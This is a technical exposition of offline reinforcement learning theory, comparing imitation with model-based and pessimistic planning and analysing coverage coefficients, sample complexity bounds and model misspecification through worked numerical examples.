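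The theorem concerns the probability of being within ε of the optimum, not the average result. A learner that flips a fair coin to choose between the models earns 0.633 half the time and 0.500 otherwise, so it averages 0.567, which is more than the expert earns.

### What is and isn't impossible

The impossibility depends on the learner having to commit to one model. Uehara and Sun's planner instead keeps every candidate model whose predictions on the logged pairs are close to those of the best-fitting model, and chooses the policy whose lowest value over these candidates is highest. In the example, the two models make identical predictions on the logged pairs, so the planner keeps both. Among deterministic policies, the highest number in the last column of the table is 0.550, for branch 8, which is the expert's branch. The planner returns this branch, which is 0.083 below the optimum and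 within the tolerance.

This works even with no data. Both candidate models give branch 8 a value of 0.550, so the planner would choose it without seeing any records. The sample complexity of this two-model class is therefore zero for this type of model-based learner, although it is infinite for another type.

If the planner may also return randomized policies, as Uehara and Sun allow, it does better than the expert. Flipping a coin between the two suspect branches for each patient has an expected reward of 0.567 under either model. In general, this policy falls short of the optimum by 2ε/3, and the expert by 5ε/6. An ethics board might well prefer the known treatment to a coin flip between two untried ones, but imitation cannot obtain the coin flip's higher expected reward.

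No method can reliably find the better branch. The data look the same in both cases, so any rule for naming the best branch for a given type of patient is right at most half the time in one of them. The two values in each row of the table sum to at most 1.133, so a learner that can't distinguish the models averages at most 0.567 over the two cases. It therefore falls short of the optimum by at least 0.067 in one of them, and no method, including imitation, can guarantee a value within 0.05 of the optimum.

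The difficulty disappears if the log contains even slight evidence of the difference. Suppose the expert takes a uniformly random branch for one patient in 100. One of the two suspect branches then appears in one episode in 400. The squared Hellinger distance between success rates of 0.633 and 0.5 is about 0.0091, so the average over all episodes is about 0.000023. By the maximum likelihood bound, about 130,000 episodes are enough to identify the true model with 95 percent probability. Certainty-equivalent planning is then good enough, because it sends each patient to the best branch.

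The log doesn't have to contain the disputed branches if the models also predict different success rates for the expert's branch. If model 1 predicts 0.55 and model 2 predicts 0.45, about 600 of the expert's episodes are enough to identify the true model, and with it the best branch for every patient type. Imitation keeps choosing the expert's branch no matter how much data it has.

### The case for imitation

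Nair and Doshi-Velez present their results as a formal justification for choosing imitation over model-based learning. Their argument includes the impossibility theorem and a comparison of upper bounds for the two methods. Only the bound for model-based learning depends on C, and they add that this dependence is necessary.

But the imitation bound only guarantees a value within ε + α of the optimum, where α is the gap between the expert's value and the optimum, whereas the model-based bound guarantees a value within ε. In the tree, α is 0.083, and more expert data doesn't reduce it. The model-based bound depends on C because the learner has to find a policy that the log may hardly cover. To match the expert, a learner only needs the log to cover the expert's policy, and the single-policy coefficient that measures this coverage is 1 when the expert collected the log.

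The example therefore supports only the claim that imitation is safer than fitting one model and planning in it when every logged action is the expert's, the expert is nearly optimal, and the candidate models disagree outside the logged data. The pessimistic planner, which is also model-based, does at least as well as imitation in this example, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer imitation to it.

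A better argument for imitation is that it needs very little data. Nair and Doshi-Velez's bound requires at least on the order of L⁶ ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes of length L, which is about 190 million when L = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this is far too pessimistic.

For a deterministic expert and a finite class Π of deterministic policies that contains the expert's, a short argument gives their rate. Consider a policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction p of the expert's episodes. It agrees with all n recorded episodes with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). So, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy in the class that matches the whole log has

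p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The learner matches the expert in every episode without a disagreement and loses at most L in any other, so its expected loss relative to the expert is at most L · ln(|Π|/δ)/n. For a million policies and the same L, ε and δ, 336 episodes are enough. The older analysis counted mistakes per step and multiplied by L twice, once because a mistake could happen at any step and again because it could lose the reward from all the remaining steps. Counting whole episodes with a mistake removes one of the two factors. Foster and colleagues fit the policy with maximum likelihood to get their general results, which also cover randomized experts. They stress that the expert can be any policy, optimal or not, so the guarantee is relative to the expert.

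With purely expert data, no method can do better than imitation in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) proves that any learner with N records from an optimal expert has a worst-case loss of order at least |S|/((1−γ)N), when the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Imitation achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes from states missing from the log, where every learner has to guess.

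Even slight impurity in the log weakens the guarantee for imitation. Let C_π be the single-policy coefficient of the optimal policy. Kumar and colleagues' bound on imitation's suboptimality contains the term (C_π − 1)/(2(1−γ)), which doesn't shrink with more data. At γ = 0.99, a C_π of only 1.002 makes this term 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible return. Their bound for a pessimistic learner has no such term and goes to zero as the log grows. C_π can exceed 1 even when the expert acts optimally, for example because patients at a new hospital arrive in different conditions from those in the log.

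A learner doesn't need to know in advance how pure its data are. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyze a pessimistic algorithm that takes no information about C_π. For problems with a single decision and at least two possible states, its loss is of order

√(|S|(C_π − 1)/N) + |S|/N

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm achieves a better rate. With 100 states and 100,000 records, this is 0.001 for expert data, the same rate as imitation, and about 0.033 at C_π = 2. For sequences of decisions, they prove that the loss also shrinks like 1/N when C_π is within about 1/N of 1, though with a worse dependence on the horizon than their lower bound.

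They also find that imitation is clearly better when there is only one state and the log contains the best action more than half the time. Choosing the most common action then fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in the number of records, N. If the best action makes up 80 percent of the log, 100 records bring the failure probability below one in a billion. The pessimistic algorithm compares observed rewards instead, and its error bound shrinks only like 1/√N. Imitation does better because it assumes the logger is usually right, which can't be learned from the rewards alone.

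## Pessimistic planning needs coverage of only one policy

The guarantee for certainty-equivalent planning contains two coefficients, one for the comparison policy π and one for the learned policy π̂. Constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO), Uehara and Sun's algorithm, removes the coefficient for π̂. It uses the same data and model class and still starts from a maximum-likelihood fit.

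### The algorithm

1. Compute the log-likelihood of the data, Σ ln M(s′ | s, a), under every candidate model M, and find the highest.
2. Keep every model whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance β of the highest.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value over the kept models. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If β = 0 and one model fits best, this is certainty-equivalent planning. Uehara and Sun also analyze the variant from the two-model example, which compares predictions on the logged pairs instead of likelihoods. It has the same guarantee up to constants, but it requires a sum over all next states for every model and logged pair, while the likelihood version requires only the probabilities of transitions that occurred.

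In the delivery robot example, suppose the corridor's destination is known, and each side door's success probability is one of the 11 values 0, 0.1, …, 1. If both recorded trips through a door reached the express dock, the best-fitting probability for that door is 1. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the log-likelihood by only 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. The theory sets β at about 124 for this class, so the planner also keeps a model in which the door's success probability is 0.1. The door's lowest value is then 0.1, which is less than the corridor's 0.85, so the robot takes the corridor.

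### The proof

Let Λ = ln(2|𝓜|/δ) and β = Λ. Let low(π) be the lowest value of π over the kept models, and let V^π be the true value of π. The proof has four steps.

**The true model is among the kept ones.** Consider the ratio of any candidate M's likelihood to that of the true model P. Each record contributes a factor M(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a), whose expected value is at most 1, so the expected value of the whole ratio is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 2|𝓜|/δ with probability at most δ/(2|𝓜|). Summing these probabilities over the class shows that, with probability at least 1−δ/2, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds P's by more than Λ, so P's log-likelihood is within β of the highest.

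**Every kept model is accurate on average over μ.** The highest log-likelihood is at least the truth's, so a kept model falls short of the truth by at most Λ. The square root of its likelihood ratio is therefore at least e^(−Λ/2). The expected value of that square root is at most exp(−n E_μ[h²]), as in the analysis of maximum likelihood, where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between M and P. By Markov's inequality again, the algorithm keeps M with probability at most

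exp(Λ/2 − n E_μ[h²])

which is below δ/(2|𝓜|) if E_μ[h²] exceeds 3Λ/(2n). So with probability at least 1−δ/2, no model with a larger error survives. Since the total variation error e satisfies e² ≤ 2h², every kept model has E_μ[e²] ≤ 3Λ/n.

**The learned policy's coefficient drops out.** For any comparison policy π,

V^π − V^π̂ = (V^π − low(π)) + (low(π) − low(π̂)) + (low(π̂) − V^π̂)

The second bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes the lowest value over the kept models. The third is never positive either, because the true model is one of them, so π̂'s lowest value over them cannot exceed its true value. In the proof for certainty-equivalent planning, the corresponding bracket was V̂^π̂ − V^π̂, which can be positive, and bounding it required the simulation lemma under π̂'s own occupancy. Here the third bracket is at most zero wherever π̂ goes, so the bound does not include C_π̂.

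**Only the comparison policy's error remains.** Let M be the kept model that gives π its lowest value. The simulation lemma and the change of distribution on the squared error give

V^π − low(π) ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · √(C_π E_μ[e²]) ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · √(3 C_π Λ/n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for n gives

n = 3γ² · C_π ln(2|𝓜|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

For the robot arm's million models, with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is about 425,000 times C_π. Certainty-equivalent planning needed about 1.09 million times C. The constant is smaller because only one simulation error is left, but the main gain comes from replacing C with C_π. In the delivery robot's log, C is at least 5,000 and C_π for the corridor is 1.01. With a single decision and 10,000 trips, the bound on the loss is √(3 · 1.01 · 124/10,000), or 0.19. This rules out a policy that always takes a side door, which loses 0.55.

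Uehara and Sun prove the result for the other variant. Their proof is longer because the constraint averages over the logged pairs, while the simulation step needs an average over μ. They use Bernstein's inequality to relate the two averages.

### Near the best covered policy

The first two steps concern only models, so the bound holds for every comparison policy at once:

V^π̂ ≥ V^π − γ/(1−γ)² · √(3 C_π Λ/n) for all π

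The learner does not have to know which policies the data cover. Suppose, in the robot-arm problem, that the optimal policy is worth 9 and has C_π = 400, while another policy is worth 8 and has C_π = 4. With 42.5 million transitions, the error term is 0.1·√C_π. Subtracting it from each policy's value gives lower bounds of 7.0 and 7.8 on the value of the learned policy, so the learned policy is worth at least 7.8. With a hundred times as much data, the bounds are 8.8 and 7.98, and the optimal policy gives the higher one.

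If the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite, then however much data there is, the guarantee only compares the learned policy with the best covered policy, which can be very poor. For example, if a log of the 20-position combination lock contains every correct move except the last, no covered policy opens the lock. Every covered policy then earns 0, so a learned policy that earns 0 satisfies the guarantee.

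If the data were collected by a logging policy, and μ is that policy's occupancy, its concentratability coefficient is 1. Pessimistic planning therefore learns a policy that is at worst slightly worse than the logging policy. Ross and Bagnell showed that certainty-equivalent planning lacks this guarantee.

A rarely visited gap in the data can also make C_π infinite while adding little to the loss. Rashidinejad and colleagues remark that the coverage condition can exclude some state-action pairs, with some added loss. In the proof above, if a fraction ξ of π's occupancy is at uncovered pairs, those pairs add at most γξ/(1−γ)² to the loss, because the error at each is at most 1. At γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.001, this bound is 0.09.

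In a discounted MDP, letting the comparison policy depend on the whole history and not just the current state does not strengthen the guarantee. For any history-dependent policy, there is a policy depending only on the current state that has the same occupancy, and therefore the same value and the same coefficient. Uehara and Sun nevertheless stress that their comparison policy may be history-dependent, which they consider valuable when the data do not cover the optimal policy.

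### Penalties instead of a search over models

With a finite number of states and actions, the learner can be pessimistic without searching over models. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty shrinks as the number of records grows. For a single decision among A actions, they choose the action with the highest

average reward − √(ln(2A/δ)/(2N(a)))

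where N(a) is the number of records of action a. For the delivery robot, with 51 routes and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.38 for a door with two trips and 0.02 for the corridor. A door with two lucky trips scores −0.38 and the corridor 0.83. For any log size from 500 records up, they construct a problem in which the best action makes up over 90 percent of the log and choosing the highest average without a penalty still loses almost 0.3 in expectation.

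The penalty also delays the adoption of real improvements. If one side door always led to the express dock, the rule would not choose it until the log contained about 133 trips through it.

For sequences of decisions, the penalty goes into value iteration. The learner repeatedly replaces Q(s, a) by

r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where P̂ is the table of observed frequencies. If b is large enough to cover the estimation error, Q underestimates the true value of the resulting policy, which does the same work as the third bracket in the CPPO proof.

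A short calculation shows how the number of states S enters the bound, and why the number of actions A does not. Let b(s, a) = k/√N(s, a), and let the comparison policy π take one action in each state. The log contains about nμ(s, π(s)) records of that action in state s, which is at least n·d(s)/C_π, where d(s) is the share of time π spends in s. The average penalty under π is then at most

Σ d(s) · k√(C_π/(n·d(s))) = k√(C_π/n) · Σ √d(s) ≤ k√(S·C_π/n)

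Only the S pairs that π uses appear in the sum. The constant k is of order 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, and the penalties add up over another 1/(1−γ) steps. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm also uses a fresh part of the data in each of roughly 1/(1−γ) sweeps, so the value estimates are independent of the data used to update them. Its loss is therefore of order √(S·C_π/((1−γ)⁵n)), up to logarithmic factors.

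### The exact rate for finite problems

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed two of the five horizon factors and proved that no algorithm can remove more. They removed the first by using all the data in every sweep. The value estimates then depend on the same records that update them, and they handle this dependence with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the estimate with one that does not use the records in question.

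The second comes from a penalty based on the observed variance of the next state's value. The simpler penalty allows for a variance of 1/(1−γ)² at every step. But the variances along a run add up to roughly the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Over 1/(1−γ) effective steps, they therefore average at most about 1/(1−γ).

The table gives the number of transitions each method needs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for 1,000 states, ten actions, C_π = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

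| Method | Transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO with all transition tables as the class | S²A·C_π/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 200 billion |
| Penalized value iteration, fresh data in each sweep | S·C_π/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 200 million |
| Penalized value iteration, variance-based penalty, data reused | S·C_π/((1−γ)³ε²) | 2 million |

The last figure is below S²A, which is ten million, so the learner may have fewer records than the table has entries. Li and colleagues point out that planning can succeed even when the estimated model is very inaccurate. Suppose an action leads to a uniformly random one of 1,000 states and the log contains 200 records of it. The fitted table puts all its probability on at most 200 states, so it misplaces at least 80 percent of the probability. But the planner only needs the average value of the next state, and an estimate from 200 draws has a standard error of at most about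 3.5 percent of the range of values. Bounds based on the total variation error e, such as CPPO's, don't account for this smaller error.

The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, S·C/((1−γ)³ε²), but the upper bound's constant is about three million and the lower bound's is 1/25,088. The theorem therefore shows how the number of samples required grows, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular dataset is large enough.

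Earlier algorithms reached the same rate only for very large datasets. The best needed about S·C_π/(1−γ)⁵ transitions before its guarantee became optimal, which at γ = 0.99 is ten billion times S·C_π. Li and colleagues' result has no such minimum. For episodes of H steps, with different transition probabilities at each step, they prove a rate of H⁴S·C_π/ε² transitions, again with a matching lower bound. The data in this setting are whole trajectories rather than independent draws, so their algorithm uses half of the trajectories to decide how many records of each state to keep from the other half, which makes the kept records nearly independent.

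### The clipped coefficient

These rates hold with a smaller coefficient than C_π. Li and colleagues define the clipped coefficient as

C_clip = max min(d^π(s, a), 1/S) / μ(s, a)

for the optimal policy π, with the maximum over all pairs. If there are 1,000 states and the optimal policy spends half its time in one of them, C_π = 5 requires that state and its best action to make up 10 percent of the log. C_clip = 5 requires only 0.02 percent.

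The earlier calculation shows why bounding C_clip is enough. Where d(s) is at most 1/S, the calculation is unchanged. In the other states, μ is at least 1/(S·C_clip), so each contributes at most d(s) · k√(S·C_clip/n) to the average penalty. The shares d(s) sum to at most 1, so these states together add at most k√(S·C_clip/n), the same order as before.

C_clip can fall to about 1/S, and then the bound no longer grows with the number of states. This requires an optimal policy that spends nearly all its time in a few states, and Li and colleagues caution that real data often lack this structure.

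The rate is less settled when the log is almost entirely an expert's. The lower bound in Rashidinejad and colleagues is

S/((1−γ)²n) + √(S(C_π − 1)/((1−γ)³n))

so it depends on C_π − 1, while the upper bounds depend on C_π unless C_π is within about 1/n of 1. At C_π = 1.01 and large n, this difference alone is a factor of about 10 in loss, or 100 in data. They conjecture that pessimistic value iteration achieves the smaller rate, and they confirm it in an example with three steps. The difficulty is that an action's score includes the estimated value of later states. A bad action that is rare in the log can therefore look good despite its larger penalty, which cannot happen when there is only one decision.

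Like C, the single-policy coefficient generally cannot be computed from the log. Li and colleagues give an example with two actions and K recorded episodes, in which the logging policy takes the second action with probability 1/K. The first action succeeds half the time, and the second's success rate is unknown. If the second action is better, C_π for the optimal policy is K. Otherwise it is K/(K−1). With K = 1,000, the coefficient is either 1,000 or 1.001, and there is a 37 percent chance that the log never records the second action. The algorithm doesn't need the coefficient as an input, but nobody can say in advance whether the log is large enough.

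### Long-run average reward

Some problems have no natural horizon, and the goal is to maximize the average reward per step over an unlimited run. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that data from the optimal policy's long-run states is not enough for these problems. This is easy to miss in the discounted setting because, as γ approaches 1, a policy's occupancy approaches its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state.

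The example has two states. Each step earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Each state has one action that stays put and one that moves to the other state with probability 1/m from state 1 and 1/T from state 2. The optimal policy stays in state 1 and tries to leave state 2, so it eventually reaches state 1 and remains there.

When m = 1,000,000 and T = 100, the log contains a million records of each action in state 1 and 100 of each action in state 2. With probability 0.37 · 0.37, or about 13 percent, no record shows a move between the states. The two actions in each state then look identical, and a learner that guesses one action per state has a one in four chance of getting both wrong. A learner that gets both wrong leaves state 1 after about a million steps on average and never returns, so its average reward is 0.

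More records from state 1 would help in this environment, but no fixed number is enough for every environment, because the chance of leaving can always be smaller. Data from state 2 solves the problem. With 1,000 records of the leaving action there, the chance of never seeing it succeed is about 0.00004. A learner that knows the way back loses only about 100 steps in a million if it chooses wrongly in state 1. If rewards were discounted with an effective horizon of 100 steps and the learner started in state 1, even the bad policy would lose almost nothing.

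To extend the result to learners that choose at random, Zurek and colleagues add many copies of the staying action to state 2, so that a random choice rarely picks the action that leaves. They also add a tiny chance of returning to state 1, so that every policy eventually does. For any m, their general theorem gives environments in which every algorithm can be more than ½ below the optimal average reward, even with m records for the optimal policy's long-run states.

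Their upper bound shows how much extra data is enough. Let T be the longest expected time the optimal policy needs to reach a suitably chosen central state from any starting state. Suppose the log contains, for every state s, at least

m · (stationary share of s) + a constant times T²

records of the optimal action, up to logarithms. The loss in average reward is then of order √(S(h+1)/m), where h is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the optimal policy's total reward in the long run. In the two-state example, h is about T. The T² term applies even to states that the optimal policy eventually leaves for good, but apart from logarithms it does not grow as m does. Their lower bound shows that a number of records proportional to T in these states can be too few, which leaves a factor of T between the two. The dependence on m, S and h is optimal up to logarithms.

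Their algorithm is again penalized value iteration, with an effective horizon equal to the total number of records. At that horizon, a penalty proportional to the largest possible value would outweigh everything else, so theirs depends on the differences in value between states. Such a penalty could make an action look worse when one of its possible outcomes improved. To prevent this, they clip the highest values that carry very little probability before computing the penalty.

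### Computation, tolerance and the model class

CPPO's search is hard to carry out outside finite problems. Planning in each kept model and choosing among the resulting policies can miss the policy with the best worst case, because that policy may not be optimal in any of the models. This was true of the expert's branch in the two-model example. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the optimization is not computationally efficient and point to robust planning, which looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable transitions.

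Robust value iteration is practical for tables if the worst transitions can be chosen separately for each state-action pair. CPPO's tolerance applies to the whole log, so a model that departs from the best fit at one pair has less room to depart elsewhere. Giving every pair the full tolerance would allow separate choices and still keep the true model, but it would also keep many worse models, so the first bracket in the proof would grow.

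Penalized value iteration takes about as much computation as ordinary value iteration, but it needs an error bound at every state-action pair. Record counts give this bound for a tabular model, and formulas exist for some models that are linear in known features. General model classes have no such bound, so CPPO uses average error instead. Uehara and Sun also propose a Bayesian algorithm that avoids CPPO's search.

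Choosing the tolerance β is a second difficulty. If β is too small, the planner may discard the true model, and the third bracket can be positive. In the delivery robot's problem, a planner that must pick one route still takes the lucky door if β is below 0.45, because every kept model then gives that door a value of at least 0.9. If β is too large, the planner becomes overcautious, and the error bound grows like √β. The theory's value of 124 is safe for every problem with the same number of models, but it is nearly 300 times what this problem needs.

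The same gap appears in a numerical test by Li and colleagues, in which a gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on coin flips that come up heads 45 percent of the time. Pessimistic value iteration beat ordinary value iteration at every sample size, and its loss shrank like n^(−0.502), close to the predicted n^(−1/2). But the constant in the penalty was 0.05, while the theorem requires a constant that they conservatively put at 16 or more. The dataset also had equally many samples of every state-action pair, so the test checked the rate but not the effect of partial coverage.

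Finally, the third bracket is safe only if the true model is in the class. Suppose it is not, and the closest candidate has prediction error e₀. If the algorithm keeps this candidate, π̂'s lowest value is at most its value in that model, and the simulation lemma gives

low(π̂) − V^π̂ ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · √(C_π̂ E_μ[e₀²])

The bound again depends on the learned policy's coefficient, C_π̂. At γ = 0.9, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and a C_π̂ of 100 allow a loss of 9 when the largest possible value is 10. Steier lists learning with a class that lacks the true model among the field's open problems, because existing guarantees for batch learning assume exact realizability and there are no sharp results on how approximation error, estimation error and coverage trade off.

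## Measuring coverage through the model class

The guarantee for pessimistic planning contains C_π because the density ratio allows for any pattern of prediction errors, including errors concentrated entirely on the worst-covered state-action pair. A restricted model class rules out most of these patterns. C_π then overstates the difficulty, because data from one region can determine the model's predictions in another, as in the combination lock where the correct action is the same in every position.

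### The model-based coefficient

Uehara and Sun therefore take the largest ratio over models instead of over state-action pairs. For a comparison policy π, their model-based coefficient is

C_π(𝓜) = max over M in 𝓜 of E_{d^π}[e_M²] / E_μ[e_M²]

where e_M is model M's total variation error, and 0/0 counts as 0. The coefficient is large only if some candidate looks nearly right on the data and is badly wrong where π goes.

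It can replace C_π in the guarantee for pessimistic planning without any other change. The proof applies the change of distribution only to the error of a kept model, and every kept model is in 𝓜.

To see that C_π(𝓜) never exceeds C_π, write w for the ratio d^π/μ. Then

E_{d^π}[e²] / E_μ[e²] = Σ μ e² w / Σ μ e²

which is a weighted average of w with weights μe². No weighted average of w exceeds its largest value, C_π. If C_π is infinite, there is nothing to prove.

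The two are equal if some candidate is correct at every pair except the one where w is largest. A class that contains every transition function on a finite set of states always includes such a candidate, so the two are equal for unrestricted finite-state models. The model-based coefficient can be much lower for smaller classes, and adding candidates never lowers it. It can fall below 1, which C_π never does, if the candidates differ more on the logged pairs than on the pairs π visits.

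In the earlier example of an expert's log and two candidate models, the expert never takes the best branch, so C_π for the optimal policy is infinite. If the models predict success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 for the expert's branch, and 0.633 and 0.5 for the optimal policy's branch, then C_π(𝓜) is (0.133/0.1)², or about 1.8. If they instead predict the same rate for the expert's branch, the denominator is zero and C_π(𝓜) is infinite too.

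### One slip probability for every state

Suppose a robot drives around a circular track with 1,000 positions and can move one position forward or back. With probability p its wheels slip and it stays where it is. The designer knows all of this except p, so 𝓜 has 101 candidates, with slip probabilities 0, 0.01, …, 1.

A candidate with slip probability q misplaces |q − p| of the probability at every state-action pair. Its average squared error is therefore (q − p)² under any distribution over state-action pairs, so the ratio is 1 for every wrong candidate, every policy and every μ.

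Now suppose the log contains only forward moves from position 1. Unless p = 1, every policy soon reaches a state-action pair missing from the log, so C_π is always ∞. But C_π(𝓜) = 1, and at δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 the bound for pessimistic planning requires about 202,000 records, all of which can be forward moves from position 1. The coefficient is also 1 for the learned policy, so certainty-equivalent planning has a similar guarantee and pessimism isn't necessary here.

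The logged pair must be informative. If the track ended in a wall and the log contained only attempts to drive into it, the robot would stay put whether or not its wheels slipped. All 101 candidates would then make the same predictions on the logged data, and the coefficient would be infinite for any policy that drives along the track.

### Factored environments

In a factored environment, the state is a list of d variables, and each variable's next value depends only on the action and a few current variables, called its parents. The patients with 30 yes-or-no findings and ten treatments fit this description if, say, each finding has two parents. A full transition table for them has about 10¹⁹ entries, while separate tables for the findings have 30 · 10 · 2³ = 2,400 entries in total.

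Uehara and Sun define a coefficient that uses the same structure. For each variable, they divide the probability of each combination of parent values and action under π by its probability under μ. The factored coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It never exceeds C_π, because the probability of a combination is a sum over full states, and every term of the sum satisfies d^π ≤ C_π μ. With uniform data, each combination of two findings and a treatment has probability 1/40, so the coefficient is at most 40, compared with the limit of 10.7 billion on C_π.

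To get a guarantee in terms of this coefficient, Uehara and Sun change the pessimistic algorithm so that it constrains each variable's model separately. The number of transitions is then of order

d · C_factored · L / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

up to logarithms, where L is the total number of entries in the small tables. The factor d appears because the error of the joint prediction can be as large as the sum of d separate errors, and the square of such a sum is at most d times the sum of the squares. For the patients, d · C_factored · L is about 2.9 million, while the corresponding product for the unrestricted class can reach about 10²⁹.

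The general coefficient already captures much of this gain. The joint error is at least as large as the largest single-variable error, so C_π(𝓜) is at most d² · C_factored, which is 36,000 for the patients. With either coefficient, the designer has to know each finding's parents.

### Coverage of feature directions

Many models in control engineering have the form

s′ = Wφ(s, a) + Gaussian noise

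where φ is a known list of features and the matrix W is unknown. A wrong candidate W′ shifts the predicted mean by (W′ − W)φ(s, a), and for small shifts the total variation distance is proportional to the length of the shift. Each row of W′ − W is a direction x in feature space, so what matters is how well the data cover directions. The relative condition number measures this:

κ = max over x of E_{d^π}[(x·φ)²] / E_μ[(x·φ)²]

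By the same weighted-average argument, κ is at most C_π. Summing over the rows shows that C_π(𝓜) is at most a constant times κ. Uehara and Sun state this second bound with an extra factor equal to the number of features.

Suppose a cart's next speed is a · speed + b · push plus noise, with a and b unknown. The logged speeds and pushes are drawn independently and uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73, so each has a mean square of 1. A policy that keeps the speed near 3 and the push near 2 stays outside this range, so C_π is infinite, but κ is only about 3² + 2² = 13.

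The log of a good controller can give much worse coverage. If the controller always pushes with minus half the current speed, the data determine only a − b/2, not a and b separately. κ is then 9 for a policy that follows the same rule at three times the speed, and infinite for a policy that breaks the rule.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the same refinement for value functions, and a tighter version that squares the average error instead of averaging the squared error. With linear value functions, the tighter version requires the data to cover only one direction, the policy's mean feature vector. If a policy's features are (3, 2) half the time and (−3, −2) otherwise, their mean is zero and the errors cancel. This guarantees an accurate estimate only of the policy's overall value, and estimates for individual states can still be wrong.

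A low-rank environment has features that the learner doesn't know in advance. Its transition function is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₖ φₖ(s, a) νₖ(s′)

and both φ and ν are unknown. In the example of hidden disease stages, φₖ(s, a) could be the probability that treatment a brings a patient with findings s to stage k, and νₖ the distribution of findings in that stage. Uehara and Sun's guarantee for this case contains κ, computed with the true φ, and a second factor, the largest ratio of π's probability for an action to the logging policy's.

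The second factor, the action ratio, is needed because the features describe only where a transition leads. The next-state distribution under π is a mixture of the distributions νₖ, weighted by π's average features, so covering the feature directions also covers the next states, but not the actions π takes in them. If doctors never prescribe a certain drug at one stage, the action ratio is infinite for a policy that does, and the low-rank structure can't make up for the missing data.

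The learner can't compute κ here because it depends on the unknown φ, but the algorithm doesn't need κ. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) also assumes partial coverage, measured by the relative condition number. It replaces the search over policies and models with a maximum-likelihood fit followed by planning in a linear model, which takes polynomial time.

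### Averaging over a posterior

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate model and updates these probabilities with the data. The result is the posterior. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, study a learner that maximizes the average value over the posterior instead of the worst value. They define

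C_Bayes = E[f(M)] / E[g(M)]

where M is drawn from the posterior, f(M) is M's average squared error under π, and g(M) is its average squared error under μ. This is a weighted average of the ratios f(M)/g(M), with weights proportional to g(M), so it never exceeds the largest of them.

Ni and colleagues use two models to show that the gap between the largest ratio f/g and C_Bayes can be infinite. To put numbers on their example, suppose model 1 has an error of 0.01 at every pair, so f and g are both 0.0001. Model 2 is right on the logged pairs and completely wrong at an unlogged pair where π spends a tenth of its time, so f = 0.1 and g = 0. The largest ratio is then infinite, but C_Bayes is about 2 if the posterior gives model 2 a probability of 0.001, and about 1,000 if the probability is one half.

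The coefficient is finite only because model 1 has some error on the data, which keeps the denominator above zero. If the true model is also in the class, more data will rule out model 1 but not model 2, which fits the data as well as the true model does. The denominator then goes to zero and C_Bayes grows without limit. A finite C_Bayes at one sample size therefore does not guarantee that the loss will vanish as the dataset grows.

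An earlier Bayesian coefficient, in Uehara and Sun, averages the ratio itself over a prior distribution of environments, each with its own optimal policy. It is infinite if any environment with positive prior probability has an infinite ratio.

Ni and colleagues also compute f(M) with π's occupancy in M, whereas Uehara and Sun use its occupancy in the true environment. They cite Uehara and Sun for the claim that the largest ratio is at most C_π, but the claim no longer holds after this change. Suppose the log comes from π, so that C_π = 1, and π spends half its time at a starting pair and half at the pair that follows. A candidate model wrongly sends 1 percent of transitions from the starting pair to an unlogged state, where its predictions are completely wrong. Then g is 0.00005 and f is 0.00505, a ratio of 101.

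The Bayesian learner's guarantee requires the coefficient to be small for both the true optimal policy and the policy the learner returns. Without pessimism, the guarantee therefore depends on the learned policy's coefficient again, although averaging makes that coefficient more likely to be finite. Ni and colleagues add a theorem in which the Bayesian policy beats the pessimistic one by a definite margin. However, their lower bound on the pessimistic policy's loss uses an argument that applies to any policy with fixed action probabilities computed from the data, so it can't by itself separate the two methods. Memory is a more convincing source of advantage, because a policy that remembers its rewards can try an unlogged action and drop it if it does badly.

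### When the class is slightly wrong

All of these gains depend on the model class being right. Suppose the robot slips 10 percent of the time at the logged position but half the time on an icy stretch of the track. The learner fits a slip probability of 0.1 everywhere. As the log grows, the set of kept models narrows around 0.1, so the pessimistic planner's uncertainty about the ice shrinks even though the log contains no data from it. Fresh data from the same μ would not expose the error. Steier distinguishes this misspecification failure from a coverage failure, in which a pessimistic learner is merely too cautious about poorly covered actions. Pessimism doesn't protect against misspecification, because the bias doesn't show up as uncertainty.

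In the slip example, if every position's slip probability is within 0.01 of a common value, the fitted probability is off by at most about 0.02 at any position. With a larger coefficient, the same variation can cause a larger error.

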